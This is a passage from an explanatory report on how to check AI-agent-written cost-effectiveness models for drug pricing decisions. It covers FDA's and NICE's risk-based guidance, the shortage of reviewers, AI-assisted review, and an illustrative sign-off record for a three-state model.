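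The costs of the two possible mistakes also differ. At £35,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £4,256 per patient if the drug works for three years, which is £212 more than the drug's extra cost at the higher price. If the drug works for only one year, the gain is worth £2,114 less than the extra cost. For 10,000 patients, the health service would gain £2.1 million in the first case and lose £21 million in the second. If these were the only two possibilities, paying £2,000 would be worthwhile only when the chance of the one-year effect was below 9%. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for errors that make the drug seem better than it is.

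A decision that is easy to reverse needs less checking beforehand. A factory manager can try a new shift pattern for a week and go back to the old one, but can't return a new building. A health service can stop paying for a drug, but it can't recover what it has spent, and it is difficult to stop treatment for patients who depend on the drug.

### The risk-based approach of the US drug regulator

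The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way to match checking to risk in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The document concerns AI models that produce evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it doesn't apply to cost-effectiveness models that an agent has written. But the reasoning carries over, because FDA adapted it from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The document is not binding, and an FDA listing still describes it as a draft.

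The process has seven steps. The developer states the question, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. The developer then plans the checks, carries them out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk has two parts. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be. FDA gives two invented examples:

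| Use of the AI model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| It checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, and staff also measure a sample from every batch | Low | High | Medium |

Measuring a sample makes the decision less dependent on the model, though a wrongly filled vial would be just as harmful. The three-state model has high influence because nothing else the committee sees combines the drug's costs and benefits in one figure. A simulation of a factory has much less influence if the manager can test the new layout on one line first.

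If the checks don't establish enough trust for the level of risk, FDA lists five possible responses. Each has an equivalent for decision models:

1. Add other evidence, such as a trial run on the factory floor.
2. Check more rigorously or collect more data.
3. Add controls that limit the damage, such as a lower price or provisional funding.
4. Change the modelling approach, for example by rebuilding the model in a tested engine.
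5. Reject the model for this use, or narrow the use.

A reviewer who can't approve a model therefore has several options besides rejecting it.

The Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on the quality of analysis, also calls for checking in proportion to the risk. It separates the roles of the commissioner, who needs the answer, the analyst, who produces it, and the assurer, who makes sure the checking was adequate. An agent can do most of an analyst's work, but a person still has to be accountable for it, and the assurer should be a different person.

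Other regulators are moving toward a similar approach. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency and FDA published ten joint principles in January 2026, including a risk-based approach over a product's whole life. The principles cover the use of AI in developing drugs, not in judging whether drugs are worth their price.

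### What NICE asks of AI-assisted models

NICE's 19 advisory best-practice principles from October 2025 deal directly with AI-assisted economic models. Four matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

The first is accountability. NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025) reports that participants in workshops that year were unsure whether the developer, the company, the external review group or the agency was responsible for an AI system's errors. NICE answers that a company can't pass responsibility to the maker of its AI tool, and that an agency using AI to assess a submission remains responsible for its own decision.

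NICE also wants companies to keep an audit trail. It should document the data, prompts and processing steps, including data sources they considered but left out, and record which language model and prompt produced each output. The workshop participants thought review groups would need access to the AI tools to replicate results, and NICE recommends sharing a self-contained copy of a private tool where feasible. But a second run can produce a different program, so a reviewer needs the exact program behind the submitted result even more than the tool.

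Companies should also measure the AI system's error rate, the time people spend on the work and, if possible, the time they need to fix errors. NICE recommends a comparison with human error rates, which requires measuring those rates too. Seeding is a practical way to measure both rates on the same model.

Finally, during early adoption, companies should consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one. Having a model to compare against would give the reviewer a strong check, but producing both cancels most of the savings. NICE accepts that agencies would need extra resources and suggests they consider assessing the AI-assisted model outside the live process.

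NICE says agencies should set clear criteria for relaxing scrutiny as tools mature, but doesn't propose any. One possible criterion is a run of paired models whose differences would not have changed a decision. The run would have to be long, because after 20 such pairs the true rate of decision-changing differences could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). NICE recommends around 70 medicines a year, so 20 pairs would be a large share of a year's work.

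The principles add to NICE's 2024 policy, *Use of AI in evidence generation*, which tells companies to declare any use of AI, explain why they chose it and report what people contributed. It also calls for careful technical and external validation, with the results included in the submission. But *Use of AI Methods in NICE Technology Appraisals* found no mention of AI in the methods of 90 appraisals published between May 2024 and June 2025.

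NICE has yet to publish more detailed rules. In February, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) listed only the 2024 policy and a statement of intent as current guidance, and described changes to NICE's methods manuals as a possibility. The framework that NICE has promised by March 2027 may go further. In November 2026, Merchant, Yosef and colleagues reported in *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment* that the people NICE consulted favoured starting with low-risk tasks under human oversight. They did not think AI systems that reason about evidence were ready for routine use in assessing it.

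### Too many models for too few reviewers

None of this adds reviewers, and an agent can write models much faster than a person can inspect them. The tool in NICE's test with Estima wrote 1,500 lines of code in 24 minutes. At that rate, it could write 20 such models in an eight-hour day, and one person reading at the recommended speed would need 300 hours to inspect them. Companies won't submit 20 models for one drug, but an agent can easily produce a new version after every meeting, and each version needs some checking.

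Few reviewers are trained for this work. Of the 46 people who answered a survey before NICE's first workshop, 54% were expert health economists, but 74% had little or no familiarity with using generative AI in health economics. Participants warned that a shortage of trained peer reviewers could allow flawed work to be published. Meanwhile, NICE aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030.

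There are three main ways to deal with the shortage, and each has a good case.

One option is to let AI systems do the first review and have people judge what they find. AI reviewers are fast enough to check every version, and they have found more planted errors than people working to a deadline. They may also review models that would otherwise get no review at all. validateHE's *validate your health-economic model*, a page promoting an AI review tool, cites research showing that under 4% of recent evaluations of early breast cancer treatments reported validating the program. The tool's developers have run it on four working models, and each report contained at least one major or critical finding, but nobody has yet confirmed that those findings are right. The tool also simulates a review group, in which six AI reviewers with separate roles write independent critiques. If all six run on the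 same language model, their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

A person may also dismiss a correct flag from an AI reviewer or accept a wrong one. When a person is part of the process, FDA recommends testing how the person and the AI system perform together. None of the trials in the previous section seems to have measured how many errors remain after people decide which flags to accept.

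Full human review ensures that at least one person understands the whole model. That person can explain it to a committee, adapt it when the evidence changes and notice when the specification makes no medical sense. Human review also preserves the skills that every other kind of checking depends on. NICE reports that people at its workshops feared junior economists would lose those skills if AI tools took over basic modelling. But reviewers miss many errors, especially late in a long reading, and there are too few of them to read every version of every model.

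The remaining option is to check one model of a disease very carefully and use it for every drug that treats the disease. If 20 appraisals shared a model, a team could spend 300 hours checking it, or 15 hours per appraisal, which is the time one person needs to read a new 1,500-line program once. Reviewers could then concentrate on the inputs and on any changes a company had made. However, a fault in the shared model could affect all 20 decisions, and a drug that works in a new way may not fit the model's structure.

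Shared models make the most sense for diseases such as diabetes and obesity, for which companies keep developing new drugs. For other diseases, AI review with human rulings is the best default, as long as people spend the time saved looking for errors that AI reviewers miss. In the earlier example, Claude and the economists shared a blind spot for one error in ten, and the chance of an error-free model was 51%. If the economists only compared the model with the specification and the sources, instead of reading all the code, and found 80% of the errors in the blind spot, the chance would rise to 58%, probably with less work. A full human reading is still worth doing when the risk is high and the result is close to the threshold.

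### A sign-off record for the three-state model

A sign-off record states what people may use the model for, what evidence supports that use, and who takes responsibility. It should fit on a page or two so that people read it. The record below is for the three-state model after the company offered to cut the price. The review and register check results are invented, but the other figures come from the model.

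| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the health service pay for the drug at £2,000 or £1,000 a year? |
| Role of the model | Only source for the cost per QALY gained. High influence, high consequence |
| Version | Content hashes of the program, specification and input table. Log of the language model and prompts |
| Result | ICER of £33,300 at £2,000 and £11,900 at £1,000 |
| Second build | An economist built a spreadsheet from the specification without seeing the program. All yearly numbers agree |
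| Black-box tests | Passed eight of NICE's nine applicable tests. Failed half of test 14 because a stronger drug lowers total costs, which is correct for this model |
| Test of the drug's effect | With the same risk of death in both states, patients live 2.882 years on either treatment, as they should |
| Review | Reviewers found nine of ten planted errors and three real ones, now corrected. Estimated real errors left: 0.3 |
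| Outside data | A patient register supports the 10% yearly risk of falling ill under usual care. No data on the drug beyond two years |
| Unsettled choices | When the health service pays (finance department), when the model counts people (economist), how long the drug works (clinician) |
| Decision at £2,000 | Do not rely on the model to show that the ICER is below £35,000. Any one of the unsettled choices could take it above |
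| Decision at £1,000 | The committee may rely on the model once the economist and the clinician have ruled on their two choices, which together could take the ICER to £39,600 |
| Reopen the decision if | More than 7.7% of Well patients on the drug fall ill each year, the price rises, or anyone changes the program or specification |
| Names | Commissioner, analyst and assurer, with dates |

The entry on remaining real errors is the least certain in the record, because it depends on ten planted errors. The 7.7% is the yearly risk at which the ICER reaches about £35,000 at the lower price, assuming the same risk in all three years. The health service can compare this figure with patients' records after the first year, long before it could observe a difference in survival.

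The assurer should refuse to sign if any entry is blank or lacks evidence. An agent can fill in most of the table from its logs, but the people named must make the two decisions themselves and be able to explain them without the agent's help.
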